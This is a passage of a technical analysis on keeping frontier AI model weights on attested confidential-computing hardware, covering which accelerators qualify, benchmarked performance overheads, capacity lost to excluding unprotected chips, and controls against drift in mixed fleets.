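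A copy of Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* from 14 November 2026 lists TPU 8tx as "coming soon", and Google has given no price or release date. Google recommends the system for inference and small-scale training and aims it at governments and regulated companies, so a lab cannot assume that Google will build enough of them to serve a popular model. For now, a lab can include TPU 8tx in its plans, but it is too early to add it to the list of approved hardware.

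### A feature has to be switched on

A chip can support confidential computing even if the machine containing it does not use the feature. According to a footnote in AMD's announcement, server makers or cloud providers must enable its security features before they work. The cloud provider then has to offer confidential machines, and the customer has to choose one and configure it correctly.

Protection can be uneven across GPUs, as it is in Google's cloud. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced general support for Hopper GPUs in Confidential Space, Google's container service. Confidential machines with a Blackwell GPU were still in preview, and they used the RTX PRO 6000, a server card quite different from the large linked systems that labs buy for their biggest models. A customer who saw "Blackwell" on a list of supported chips could easily have assumed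 that it included those larger systems.

Large customers may be able to get more than the standard catalogue offers. The same announcement describes an arrangement with Apple that uses Blackwell GPUs, Intel's confidential virtual machines and host software that the two companies developed together. Apple wants to protect its users' data, but the hardware would also suit a lab that wants to protect weights. Anthropic and OpenAI spend enough on computing that they could probably ask for something similar.

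Anthropic gets its NVIDIA capacity from four suppliers, and neither Forlini nor Tom's Hardware reports whether any of those contracts requires confidential mode. Some suppliers may have it enabled, and others may never have tested it at the scale of a frontier model. A lab should count a GPU as protected only when that particular machine has sent an attestation showing that the mode is enabled, regardless of the features listed on its data sheet.

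It also helps if the company that checks the attestation is not the one that runs the machine. Google now lets Confidential Space customers use Intel's verification service. A lab with its own KMS could go further and check the attestation itself.

### Whether one standard can cover the fleet

A lab could set its standard at any of several levels of strictness. The table shows which chips could meet each requirement, assuming the provider has switched the features on.

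| Requirement | Could meet it | Does not meet it, or has not shown that it does |
|---|---|---|
| The chip shuts out the host, has an encrypted host link and signs its own evidence | Hopper, Blackwell, Vera Rubin | AMD Instinct, Trainium, every TPU |
| All of that, with protected links between chips | Blackwell, Vera Rubin | Hopper as well |
| A confidential virtual machine with an encrypted, authenticated link to the accelerator | NVIDIA's three generations, AMD Instinct; TPU 8tx once it is available | Trainium, Ironwood, TPU 8t and 8i |
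| A host that keeps operators out and attests to its software | AWS machines, including those with Trainium | Any provider that has not supplied similar evidence |

On the public evidence, none of these requirements would allow restricted weights on Anthropic's whole fleet. The strictest two would confine the weights to NVIDIA's GPUs, which account for about a third of the contracts by value. The third requirement would add AMD's small share, plus any TPUs that Google supplies as TPU 8tx. As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of Anthropic's TPU spending went on such systems, that would add about five percentage points.

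The most lenient requirement is the only one for which Trainium has public evidence. To meet it across its fleet, Anthropic would also need evidence like AWS's from Google and from each company that supplies its NVIDIA GPUs, unless it relied on native protection there. A smaller provider that rents out Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode easily meets the strict standard but might fail the lenient one because nobody has examined its hypervisor.

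A lab could apply one rule across several chips by writing the standard as an outcome, such as that no administrator of the host can read the weights. It might then accept a signed statement from the GPU on a Blackwell machine and AWS's own assurances on a Trainium machine. But using the Trainium machine would still require trusting the hypervisor, so a lab worried about a cloud company's own engineers would have good reason to refuse it.

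NVIDIA and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and Google has not published enough about TPU 8tx to show that it protects against them. If a lab reads RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks literally, it cannot approve any of these accelerators on the chip's protection alone.

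## What the restriction costs in speed and capacity

Confining restricted weights to attested accelerators reduces a lab's computing capacity in two ways. The protected chips run more slowly with protection turned on, and the restricted model can no longer run on the rest of the fleet. Most published research measures only the slowdown, which can be as low as a few percent on recent NVIDIA GPUs. In a mixed fleet, excluding the other chips usually reduces capacity far more.

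### A paired test on eight Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a single server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. Each workload ran twice on the same GPUs, with the same disks and model files, first with the GPUs' confidential mode and a confidential virtual machine, then with neither. The difference is therefore the combined slowdown from protecting the host and the GPUs.

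| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% of throughput in most tests |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
| Inference on one GPU, with unpatched software | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 11 to 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 24% longer |

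Asad and Grunseid summarise these results as a loss in throughput, the number of tokens the system produces per second, of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference, 30 to 40% for poorly configured inference, and 10 to 13% for training. The training range leaves out the 8-bit result.

The low inference figures also depend on the kind of request. The four-GPU and eight-GPU results come from a model with 229 billion weights that answered 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so small differences between workloads mean little.

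The GPUs did arithmetic almost as fast with protection on as with it off. Nearly all the slowdown came from communication between the host and a GPU or between GPUs. Protection took up only 700 megabytes of each GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory.

### Commands from the host

The host submits work to a GPU as small programs called kernels. In confidential mode, these submissions travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12. They treat this increase as a minimum because it rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs formed one protected group.

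The twelve microseconds matter because generating a single token can take hundreds of submissions. To isolate the effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a 36-layer model and makes about 181 submissions per step. They first ran it with separate submissions, then recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the host can start with one command.

| How the host submits the work | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Ratio |
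|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 |
| The whole step as one graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both cases. The graph removes most of the penalty because the host submits one encrypted command instead of 181. However, 181 submissions at 12 microseconds each would add only about 2,200 microseconds, while the measured gap without the graph was about 3,700. The 12-microsecond figure therefore gives a rough estimate of the time added per step, and that estimate is probably too low.

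Production software rarely records a whole step as a single graph. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, splits the graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 submissions per step. In a test with eight simultaneous requests, protection reduced its throughput by a third. Serving more requests at once makes each step longer, but the time protection adds stays about the same, so Asad and Grunseid expect the penalty to fall towards 15% at production batch sizes.

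The other large software slowdown comes from copying each new token back to the host. Serving programs normally do this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program and leaves the GPU idle. This accounts for the 34 to 39% loss on an unpatched version of SGLang, another serving program. A patch that moves the copy to a separate thread restored the overlap and cut the loss to under 1% in most tests.

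Those two SGLang results come from models with 8 billion and 72 billion weights. The larger model's steps take longer, so a fixed delay would have slowed it proportionally less even without the patch. But the patch clearly helps, since in another single-GPU measurement it reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which Asad and Grunseid report as matching the unprotected speed.

### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

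Encrypting the traffic between Blackwell GPUs also slows it. Asad and Grunseid found that direct transfers lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth and very small messages took about four times as long. They report a 10% loss for operations that combine data from all the GPUs, but the bandwidths in the same table work out to a loss of 13 to 16%.

A software patch cannot remove this slowdown, but a lab can reduce it by having the GPUs exchange less data. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and must combine their results at every layer. In expert parallelism, each GPU holds whole sections of a mixture-of-experts model, so there is less to combine. With 32,000-token prompts, a model that used tensor parallelism lost 14.5% of its throughput, while a different model that avoided it lost 1.9%. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

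This traffic also explains why short answers have more overhead per token. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt but much less for each token they generate, so a long answer spreads the prompt's overhead over more tokens.

Training also slows for this reason, since the GPUs have to combine results throughout each step. With protection on, the time per step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a conventional model with 41 billion weights, and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. The 8-bit run slowed more because encrypted communication took up a larger share of its step. On this server, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit even without protection, so there was little reason to use it. Where 8-bit training is faster, protection may cancel some of the gain.

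Some sources still cite much higher figures for training. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with their own software. Their result is poor evidence about Blackwell, but their technique of grouping small messages into larger ones may still be useful. It reduced the slowdown for their largest model from 41.6 times to about 3.

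### Whether other tests agree

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the technology is fast. NVIDIA has a similar interest, and its blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on its newer B300 GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026) also tested the B300 in *The Serialized Bridge*. They work for Phala, another confidential-computing company, but their results are less favorable.

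Three groups tested single GPUs from the older Hopper generation:

- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, are academics at ETH Zurich who received funding and hardware from Intel.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, work at Mozilla Anonym.
- Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, come from TU Dresden and two companies, and were testing a confidential-computing system of their own.

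| Test | GPU | Reported cost for inference |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0 to 7.5% less throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13 to 27% less throughput in most tests with default settings |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4 to 8% throughput penalty |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | About 10 to 17% less throughput as load increased |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 35 to 63% throughput overhead |

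NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance with confidential computing, but performance fell by 2% or less in only two of its 14 test combinations. The average loss was about 5% with short prompts and 3% with longer ones. NVIDIA used patches like those in the B200 benchmark, so its figures also come from carefully tuned software.

Yin and Wang found that turning off overlapping, a one-line change, helps on software without the patches. The protected server was then only 1% slower than an unprotected server with the same setting. But an unprotected server runs faster with overlapping on, and the protected server was still about 9% slower than that faster setup, which is the one a lab would give up. An experimental patch reduced the gap to about 8% at high load. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs because they had limited time with the hardware.

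The penalty can grow as GPUs improve. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, because the B300 does arithmetic faster but its encrypted link to the host is no faster. The next generation of GPUs may therefore not remove the penalty.

The highest figures in the table come from a small model, with 8 billion weights, running short prompts, where fixed overhead is a large share of the work. The loss shrank as Schambach and colleagues increased the batch size. The Mozilla results may be closer to what a customer gets from an ordinary cloud service. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point on similar machines. Their larger model reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it.

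This evidence suggests that labs can keep the loss to 1 to 3% with patched software and long answers. A lab that hasn't measured its own workload might more safely plan for 5 to 10% on tuned Blackwell servers. The loss would probably be considerably larger if the lab turned on confidential computing without tuning.

### Loading the weights

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted link that carries weights from the host to a GPU, compared with 51.6 gigabytes per second without protection. Each GPU has its own encrypted session. If a lab divides 1 terabyte of weights evenly among eight GPUs, each receives 125 gigabytes, which takes about 12.5 seconds with protection and about 2.4 seconds without it.

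An extra 10 seconds is trivial for a server that then runs for days. Attestation adds little more. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds, but it would probably take longer in practice because their verifier was on the same machine and skipped some checks. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual requests.

The 12.5-second load time is possible only if storage can supply the data fast enough and the software keeps all eight links busy. Yin and Wang report that a 59-gibibyte model took 287 seconds to load on a protected B300 with the default program and 8.4 seconds with one they had tuned. At the default program's speed, each GPU in the example would need more than nine minutes to load its share.

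Loading matters more when one GPU switches between several models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models on an H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, mainly because the protected GPU took longer to load each model. A lab with several restricted models should therefore give each one its own GPUs where it can.

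### The capacity that exclusion removes

If 60 of the 100 equal units of computing capacity in a hypothetical fleet have the required protection, a strict rule makes the other 40 unavailable to the restricted model. If protection slows the remaining 60 units by 3%, they do the work of 58.2 ordinary units, a further loss of 1.8.

Exclusion remains the larger cost in this fleet even with the worst slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for inference with standard software.

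| Use of the 60 protected units | Effective capacity | Lost to slowdown | Lost to exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with 3% less throughput | 58.2 | 1.8 | 40 |
| Training with steps that take 13% longer | 53.1 | 6.9 | 40 |
| Inference with 39% less throughput | 36.6 | 23.4 | 40 |

If confidential computing slows protected units by 3%, excluding unprotected units loses more capacity than the slowdown does once they exceed about 3% of the fleet. Many labs are far past that point because several of the chips they use lack native protection. If 95 of 100 units were protected but the software was badly configured, the slowdown would reduce capacity more than excluding the other five.

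If the lab has other work, such as serving less sensitive models, it can use the 40 excluded units for that. The rule becomes a serious constraint when demand for the restricted model exceeds the protected capacity. If the model needs 50 units of capacity, the lab can serve it with 51.5 protected units, a loss of only 1.5. If it needs 80, the lab is 21.8 units short, which creates pressure to grant exceptions.

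Better software cannot fill a gap of that size, because eliminating the 3% slowdown would recover only 1.8 units. To provide all 100 units for the restricted model, the lab would need about 103 protected units, or 43 more than it has. It would have to buy or rent them, or wait for its suppliers to protect more of their chips.

### Larger deployments

The B200 benchmark covers a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between hosts, start-up time or attestation time, and they did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out. The missing data on traffic between hosts matters most for estimating training overhead, because a frontier training run uses many servers.

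In an ordinary cluster, a network card can use GPUDirect RDMA to read a GPU's memory directly. On the system Chrapek and colleagues tested, confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through both hosts' processors and cross the slow encrypted links. They give a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines in the cloud, compared with 40 without protection. At those speeds, sending 100 gigabytes takes about 33 seconds instead of 2.5.

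The 10 to 13% training penalty could therefore be much higher when training runs across many hosts. Larger protected groups, such as Vera Rubin's 72-GPU racks, would keep more of the traffic on fast links. TDISP may eventually let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly inside the protected boundary. The B200 benchmark did not include either of these.

A lab could settle much of this by repeating the paired test with a frontier-sized model on one, two, eight and more hosts. It should compare each protected run with the fastest unprotected configuration, because disabling a useful feature in both runs would hide the slowdown from losing it. If the inference penalty stays near 3% as hosts are added, the lab can concentrate on obtaining more protected chips. If training slows sharply across several hosts, the lab may have to limit the rule to inference or protect its training clusters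 in another way.

The test should also run for weeks and include restarts. Asad and Grunseid rebooted the system between runs because earlier work could leave a GPU in a faulty state, so their results may not reflect daily use. One early run showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually lost 2%. Engineers may take longer to find such faults in confidential mode, which disables the usual tools for examining work on the GPU because they could leak protected data. Restarting a large cluster would also show whether the attestation service can approve thousands of machines at once without delays.

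## How the restriction erodes as a fleet becomes more mixed

A lab can adopt a sound rule and still find, a year later, that restricted weights are on machines nobody approved. This gradual departure from the rule is called drift. According to elsiejang1, the rule gets harder to keep as a lab's hardware becomes more varied. The post gives no example, so the argument has to rest on how the systems work and on evidence from similar ones.

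Attestation prevents some drift. If someone changes the measured software on an approved server, the measurements no longer match the reference values and the key management service (KMS) withholds the key. The server then can't run the model, which causes an outage but doesn't leak the weights. The more dangerous changes leave a key available: someone loosens the policy, alters a setting that the hardware doesn't measure, or copies the weights outside the KMS's control.

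### One policy, several verifiers

A lab might write a single rule, such as releasing the key only to machines with current firmware and debugging turned off, but checking it takes different code for each kind of hardware. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) explains that each type of TEE has its own evidence format, and that some of the fields a policy has to check follow conventions specific to Intel or AMD.

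Attestation formats outnumber chip makers because clouds wrap the hardware's evidence in their own formats. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as four platforms, since each has one format on an ordinary server and another on Microsoft's Azure.

Verifiers for the same hardware can also disagree. An AMD processor's attestation report includes its firmware version, and AMD separately certifies the version in the certificate for the signing key. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp relied only on the version in the report, so a machine with old, compromised firmware could pass as up to date, and that Meta fixed this before launch. A lab with several verifiers might fix this flaw in one and miss it in another, so that the same processor would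 fail the check in one cloud but pass it in another.

Some rules have no equivalent on other hardware. For example, AWS's attestation document doesn't list the hypervisor's version, so a verifier can't enforce a minimum. The engineer who writes the AWS check has to decide whether a missing version counts as a failure or a pass. If it counts as a failure, no AWS machine qualifies. If it counts as a pass, the policy is weaker on AWS than elsewhere, and the difference may not appear in the written rule.

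A lab could put all the checks in one program, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that a bug in the code for one chip could then let an attacker take over the checks for every other. This is because Trustee and similar software run each platform's code directly on the verifier. A small batch of unusual chips could therefore endanger the weights on a lab's best-protected servers. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues base this argument on the software's design and do not report an attack. They propose running each platform's code in a sandbox.

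### Updates that change the reference values

An update to measured firmware or software changes the measurements, so the verifier needs new reference values before the updated machines can obtain the key. The B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested used particular versions of the kernel, the virtual machine's firmware, Intel's TDX module and NVIDIA's driver, among other components. If four such components each changed once a quarter on each of four chip families, the lab would have to approve 64 changes a year, more than one a week, not counting changes to its own code.

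Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes a strict check in a live service that runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta releases a new base image for its confidential virtual machines every week to include kernel fixes, and each image expires within weeks. The code inside the virtual machine accepts only the GPU firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres. If it finds another version, the machine shuts down. Updating the GPU firmware before the matching image is ready would therefore cause an outage.

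That is the safe way to fail, but it puts pressure on whoever is on duty. For example, a cloud company might install new firmware on a Friday evening and leave a third of a lab's protected servers unable to obtain the key. The correct response is to verify the new firmware and add its reference values, which may take until Monday. Accepting any version that the manufacturer has signed would restore service within minutes, but it would also admit old versions with known flaws, and on Monday everything would appear to be working. Meta's white paper doesn't describe anyone loosening a check in this way.

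Engineers may also need outside help to get the right versions in place. Razor, an engineering consultancy, set up four servers for a client, each with eight H100s. The servers had trouble starting when Razor's engineers turned on TDX. They worked with Intel and the server maker, Supermicro, to trace the problem to firmware, and fixed it with the right versions for the motherboard and the GPUs. Razor had built its prototype on AMD's SEV-SNP, so the host's protection scheme changed between the test and production machines. Razor did not relax its checks, and its software launches a confidential virtual machine only if the host passes validation. This account comes from a marketing page about one client.

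A lab also has to revoke software quickly when it discovers a flaw in it. Meta publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a machine can't rely on an old list for long. A lab with verifiers in several clouds would have to update all of them, and an attacker could still use the revoked version in any cloud the lab hadn't yet updated.

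### Copies for each kind of chip

Different chips work best with different number formats and memory layouts, so a lab that runs a model on several of them may keep a separate version of the weights for each. It may convert the weights to another file layout, store each weight in fewer bits, or split the weights into a different number of pieces to match the chips sharing the work. Asad and Grunseid tested models in four number formats, with between 4 and 16 bits per weight.

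A lab with one base model and two fine-tuned variants, each at two levels of compression for four chip families, would have 24 copies, not counting backups. A compressed copy is more convenient to steal than the original, though it may look less important. A four-bit copy is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit one, and the lab has probably tested that it works.

A copy of the weights can easily lose its restricted label. Suppose the label is a tag in the lab's storage system. A conversion program reads the weights and writes a new file. Unless the programmer made the program copy the tag and encrypt the output under the restricted key, the new file is an ordinary file with a new name. Security staff can't find it by searching for the original's hash, because conversion changes the hash.

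Fine-tuned variants can lose the label because of a misunderstanding. A team might store only its changes to the base model, in a small file that is useless on its own. If someone later merges those changes into the full weights, the new file contains the whole restricted model, perhaps under the name of a minor project.

The virtual machines in Meta's service load a model only if its hash appears in a log kept by an outside company. A converted copy has a different hash, so it won't load without its own entry. But the log can't stop someone from running an unrecorded copy on an unprotected server. That matters less to Meta, which built the service to protect users' messages, than it would to a lab protecting its weights.

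Training produces many more copies of the weights, because labs save snapshots, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume after a failure. A lab that saved one every two hours during a 90-day run would make 1,080, and the last few would be nearly as capable as the finished model. *AI Security Priorities* notes that checkpoints can represent months of computing, while current work on confidential computing focuses mainly on inference. If the restriction begins only when the lab releases the model, a thief can take a late checkpoint instead.

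Converting a copy of the weights for a new chip can itself break the rule, because the conversion program needs the decrypted weights. If the chip maker's tools run only on servers with that chip, and those servers don't qualify, the lab would have to expose the weights before it could use the chip to serve customers.

### Debugging outside the protected service

Engineers sometimes have a legitimate reason to leave protected mode, because it disables some of the tools they would use to find out why a model is slow or gives wrong answers.

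On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still runs in protected mode but no longer records what the GPU is doing. The GPU's event timers also become unreliable and can give negative durations, so tuning software that uses them to find the fastest version of a computation may choose the wrong one. NVIDIA restricted both the profiler and the timers to prevent leaks. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands.

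An engineer could expose restricted weights by using them in debug mode, which does little harm in a benchmark, or by moving the model to an unprotected server for an afternoon. The pressure to do either is probably greatest when a lab adopts a new kind of chip, because the chip's software is least mature then. That chip may also have the weakest protection in the fleet.

Meta shows that a company can run a service without this kind of access. It has disabled remote login and console access on its production machines. After setup, a machine's log messages can leave only if they match developer-approved patterns in the attested image. Operators can see basic figures such as processor use and GPU temperature, and run a limited set of diagnostic commands.

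Serving finished models is a narrower task than most of what a lab does. Training and evaluation teams change their code often, and may use separate machines whose settings nobody compares with those of the serving fleet. *AI Security Priorities* lists two obstacles to wider use of confidential computing: a lack of monitoring tools that work within its boundaries, and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the enclave. During an outage, an engineer may turn the protection off to find the fault.

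### Launches, outages and shortages

The example fleet of 100 units, 60 of them protected, can serve a restricted model that needs 50 units of capacity. If a fault disables 15 protected units, the remaining 45 provide only about 44 units of capacity after the 3% slowdown. The lab is then about six units short, while its 40 unprotected units may have spare capacity. A popular launch could cause the same shortage by raising demand.

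Whether the restriction erodes depends partly on the software that assigns work to chips. If the software only prefers protected chips, it will try unprotected ones when the protected ones are full. If it requires protected chips, some requests will fail, and a manager has to decide whether to grant an exception. In either case, the key management service should not release the key for the weights to an unapproved chip, so running the model there would also require someone to change the key release policy.

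A temporary exception made during a shortage of protected chips can outlast the shortage. To use other chips, the lab needs a converted copy of the weights, a new entry in the key policy, and, if the chip supports attestation, new reference values. When protected capacity returns, the traffic moves back, but nobody has an urgent reason to delete the copy or the permission, so both are still there at the next shortage.

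Staff are also more likely to postpone updates during shortages, because a server cannot answer requests while it restarts. The fleet then falls behind on the manufacturers' fixes and has little spare capacity to catch up.

If a vulnerability weakened the guarantees of Meta's private AI service and no fix was close, Meta would consider switching off the service and the features that depend on it. People could still send messages on WhatsApp. A lab that switched off its best model would lose much more, because it would be withdrawing its main product.

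### Resale and customers' own sites

Labs also sell their models through other companies' platforms. *AI Security Priorities* describes OpenAI's work with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon, on confidential inference. It says that companies in such partnerships share sensitive information, including know-how about running large models. It also says that confidential computing should let labs run closed models on customers' own servers and on internet providers' equipment.

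These arrangements divide responsibility for the rule. The chip maker publishes reference values and announces flaws. The cloud company installs firmware and decides which machines offer confidential mode. A customer with its own site controls the building and decides when servers may restart. The lab owns the weights but might not operate any of the machines.

Suppose a chip maker fixes a serious flaw on 1 October. A cloud company has agreed to install such fixes within 30 days, and a bank that hosts the model allows no restarts until January. Both are keeping their agreements. The lab must either cut off a paying customer or keep releasing the key to firmware with a known flaw. If nobody settled in advance who decides, the model will probably keep running.

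Hosts also supply settings and virtual devices to the machines they run, and attestation may not cover all of these. Trail of Bits found that Meta's measurements left out configuration files and hardware descriptions that the host provided. Someone who controlled the host could have used either to access users' messages without causing attestation to fail. NCC Group (2025) separately found that the hypervisor could have given the virtual machine unnecessary network connections, through which private data might have leaked. Meta could overlook these gaps even though it operates the whole service. A lab would have to look for them under each cloud company's hypervisor, because an image that is safe on one host may accept something harmful from another.

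### An example with sixty configurations

Suppose a lab runs a restricted model on four kinds of chip at five sites, with three versions of its serving software. If it uses every combination, it must keep 60 configurations compliant with the restriction. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance per month of an unapproved change, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unapproved change in a given month is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

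With one kind of chip and one software version at the same five sites, the lab would have five configurations and a monthly chance of about 5%. To match that with 60 configurations, it would have to make each one about twelve times as reliable.

Most unapproved changes would not expose the weights, and their effect depends on how long they last. The lab in this example can expect 0.6 changes a month. An average of 0.6 are in place at any time if each lasts a month before someone corrects it, and 3.6 if each lasts six months.

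The assumption of independence is unrealistic because configurations share staff, software and suppliers, so a single mistake can affect several at once. The next table keeps each configuration's risk at 1% a month but changes how many go wrong together.

| How unapproved changes occur | Chance of at least one in a month | Configurations affected by each |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 45% | 1 |
| In 12 independent groups of five | 11% | 5 |
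| In the whole fleet at once | 1% | 60 |

The average number of affected configurations is 0.6 a month in all three cases. When failures share a cause, they occur in fewer months but affect more configurations at once. For example, a mistake in a central key policy could expose the weights at every site. A thief needs only one readable copy, so a lab might still prefer one rare failure to frequent small ones, provided that it guards the central policy well. But a failure across the whole fleet gives staff at every provider a chance to steal the weights.

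A launch or shortage, by contrast, makes mistakes more likely everywhere in the same month. If the risk for each configuration rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one unapproved change rises to about 95%, even if teams make mistakes independently.

AI agents may be another cause of errors shared across sites. *AI Security Priorities* warns that agents are changing software and configurations faster than people can review the changes. Agents trained on similar data are also likely to miss the same problems, so a lab that used one agent to check another's work could approve the same error at many sites.

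### Evidence from audits and a survey

The audits of Meta's service give the most detailed evidence of the flaws that can occur in a protected system, even one that uses a single pairing of processor and GPU. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, including eight of high severity, and NCC Group found 21. The two lists probably overlap. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed.

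These mistakes show how many details a careful company can get wrong, but they occurred in a new system, so they do not show how fast an established one drifts. Trail of Bits, which sells such audits, expects other deployments to repeat them. It says Meta would have found many of them by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input. A lab with a mixed fleet would need to run such tests on every combination of chip and host.

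The main survey covers far more organisations but provides less evidence about drift. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 600 managers by the research company IDC. Asked about the challenges of adopting confidential computing, 84.5% named validating chains of attestation, 68.2% inconsistent approaches among cloud providers, and 62.2% a lack of standardisation.

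The Confidential Computing Consortium sponsored the survey, and the respondents came from organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees in 15 industries, not from AI labs specifically. Only 18% of the organisations used confidential computing in production, so few of the managers could have seen a protected fleet change over several years. 13.7% of respondents reported difficulty setting up and enforcing policies for enclaves, which was the answer closest to drift.

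## Operational controls that keep weights on approved hardware

A lab that restricts its weights to protected hardware has to control every copy, from the first training checkpoint to the last backup. Some of the tools already exist, including a draft format for attestation results, open-source software that releases keys, and vendors' reference designs. Rules for model weights are less developed, and NIST is still preparing a set of controls for AI systems that covers weights among other components. Each lab therefore has to decide many details itself, such as how a converted copy keeps its label and when an exception ends.

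A capacity shortage can test all of these controls. Suppose a lab has 60 units of natively protected capacity and uses 45 for a restricted model and 15 for a less sensitive one. If protection reduces throughput by 3%, the 45 units do the work of about 43.7 unprotected ones. A successful launch then raises demand for the restricted model to 55 units. The lab has just rented a 20-unit cluster that is still idle and whose accelerators have no native protection. The cloud company relies on platform isolation, and only the host can attest. The product team asks to serve the restricted model on that cluster.

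### Labelling every copy

The lab's inventory should list every copy of the weights, starting with the first checkpoint. Each entry gives the copy's parent, location, key and owner, and the hardware that may decrypt it. Farmer and Abutouq, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser, report that a NIST draft urges organisations to keep inventories of their models, keys and datasets. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), another NIST draft, calls for records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. A lab would have to extend those records to every copy made from the weights.

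Derived copies should inherit the restricted label automatically. One way is to send all conversions, merges and compressions through a single service. The service decrypts the source on approved hardware, encrypts the result under a restricted key, and adds an inventory entry that names the source. Removing the label should require two people. A smaller model trained on the restricted model's answers contains none of its weights, so the lab has to decide separately whether to restrict it.

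Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes distributing weights as encrypted, signed container images that stay unreadable until attestation succeeds. Red Hat presents this as exploratory work, not as a supported product.

In the example, the new cluster's chips need a converted copy of the restricted model. The lab decides not to make one until somebody has approved the hardware. If an engineer used the conversion service anyway, the copy would carry the restricted label and the new cluster could not get the copy's key.

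The inventory misses any copy that someone makes outside the service. A researcher with full access to the weights can save them under another name. The lab can search its storage for unlisted files large enough to hold a model, but this will not find a copy split into small pieces.

### Approving hardware and firmware

The list of approved hardware should specify whole configurations, because an accelerator's protection can depend on the machine around it. Each entry would give the accelerator, the host processor, their firmware versions, the cloud and site, and the models that may run there. Entries should also identify the individual machines, so that a genuine chip in an unknown location does not qualify.

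NIST has long had a similar control for software, which blocks every program except those on an approved list. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply this control to all systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights. They also ban interactive coding on those systems, so engineers have to test and sign their code before it reaches the weights. NIST lets each organisation choose how often to review the list. A lab could naturally extend the rule to chips and firmware, and might review those entries every quarter.

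Before adding an entry, the lab should test the hardware with a dummy model. The test should include failures, such as turning off confidential mode and checking that the machine can no longer get a key. The lab in the example tests the new cluster and finds that the host signs a statement about its software, but the accelerators sign nothing. It therefore approves the cluster only for less sensitive models.

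A list of approved hardware records what the lab knew when it tested it, so the list does not protect against an undiscovered flaw or a machine that someone has since opened and modified.

### One policy for several kinds of chip

A policy can cover several chip families if each verifier translates its evidence into the same few claims. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, defines eight such claims, each with a numerical value. Values from 2 to 31 mean that the verifier found the machine sound in that respect, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 mean that it found the machine untrustworthy. A value of 0 means that the verifier makes no assertion. If several values apply, the verifier must report one from the worst category.

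The draft is unfinished and was due to expire on 19 November 2026, but software already uses its vocabulary. The attestation service in Trustee, the Confidential Containers project's open-source verifier, has a separate module for each platform and returns results in one common format. Trustee's default rules cover Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines when they start in the project's standard way. For anything else, the lab has to write its own rules to translate the results.

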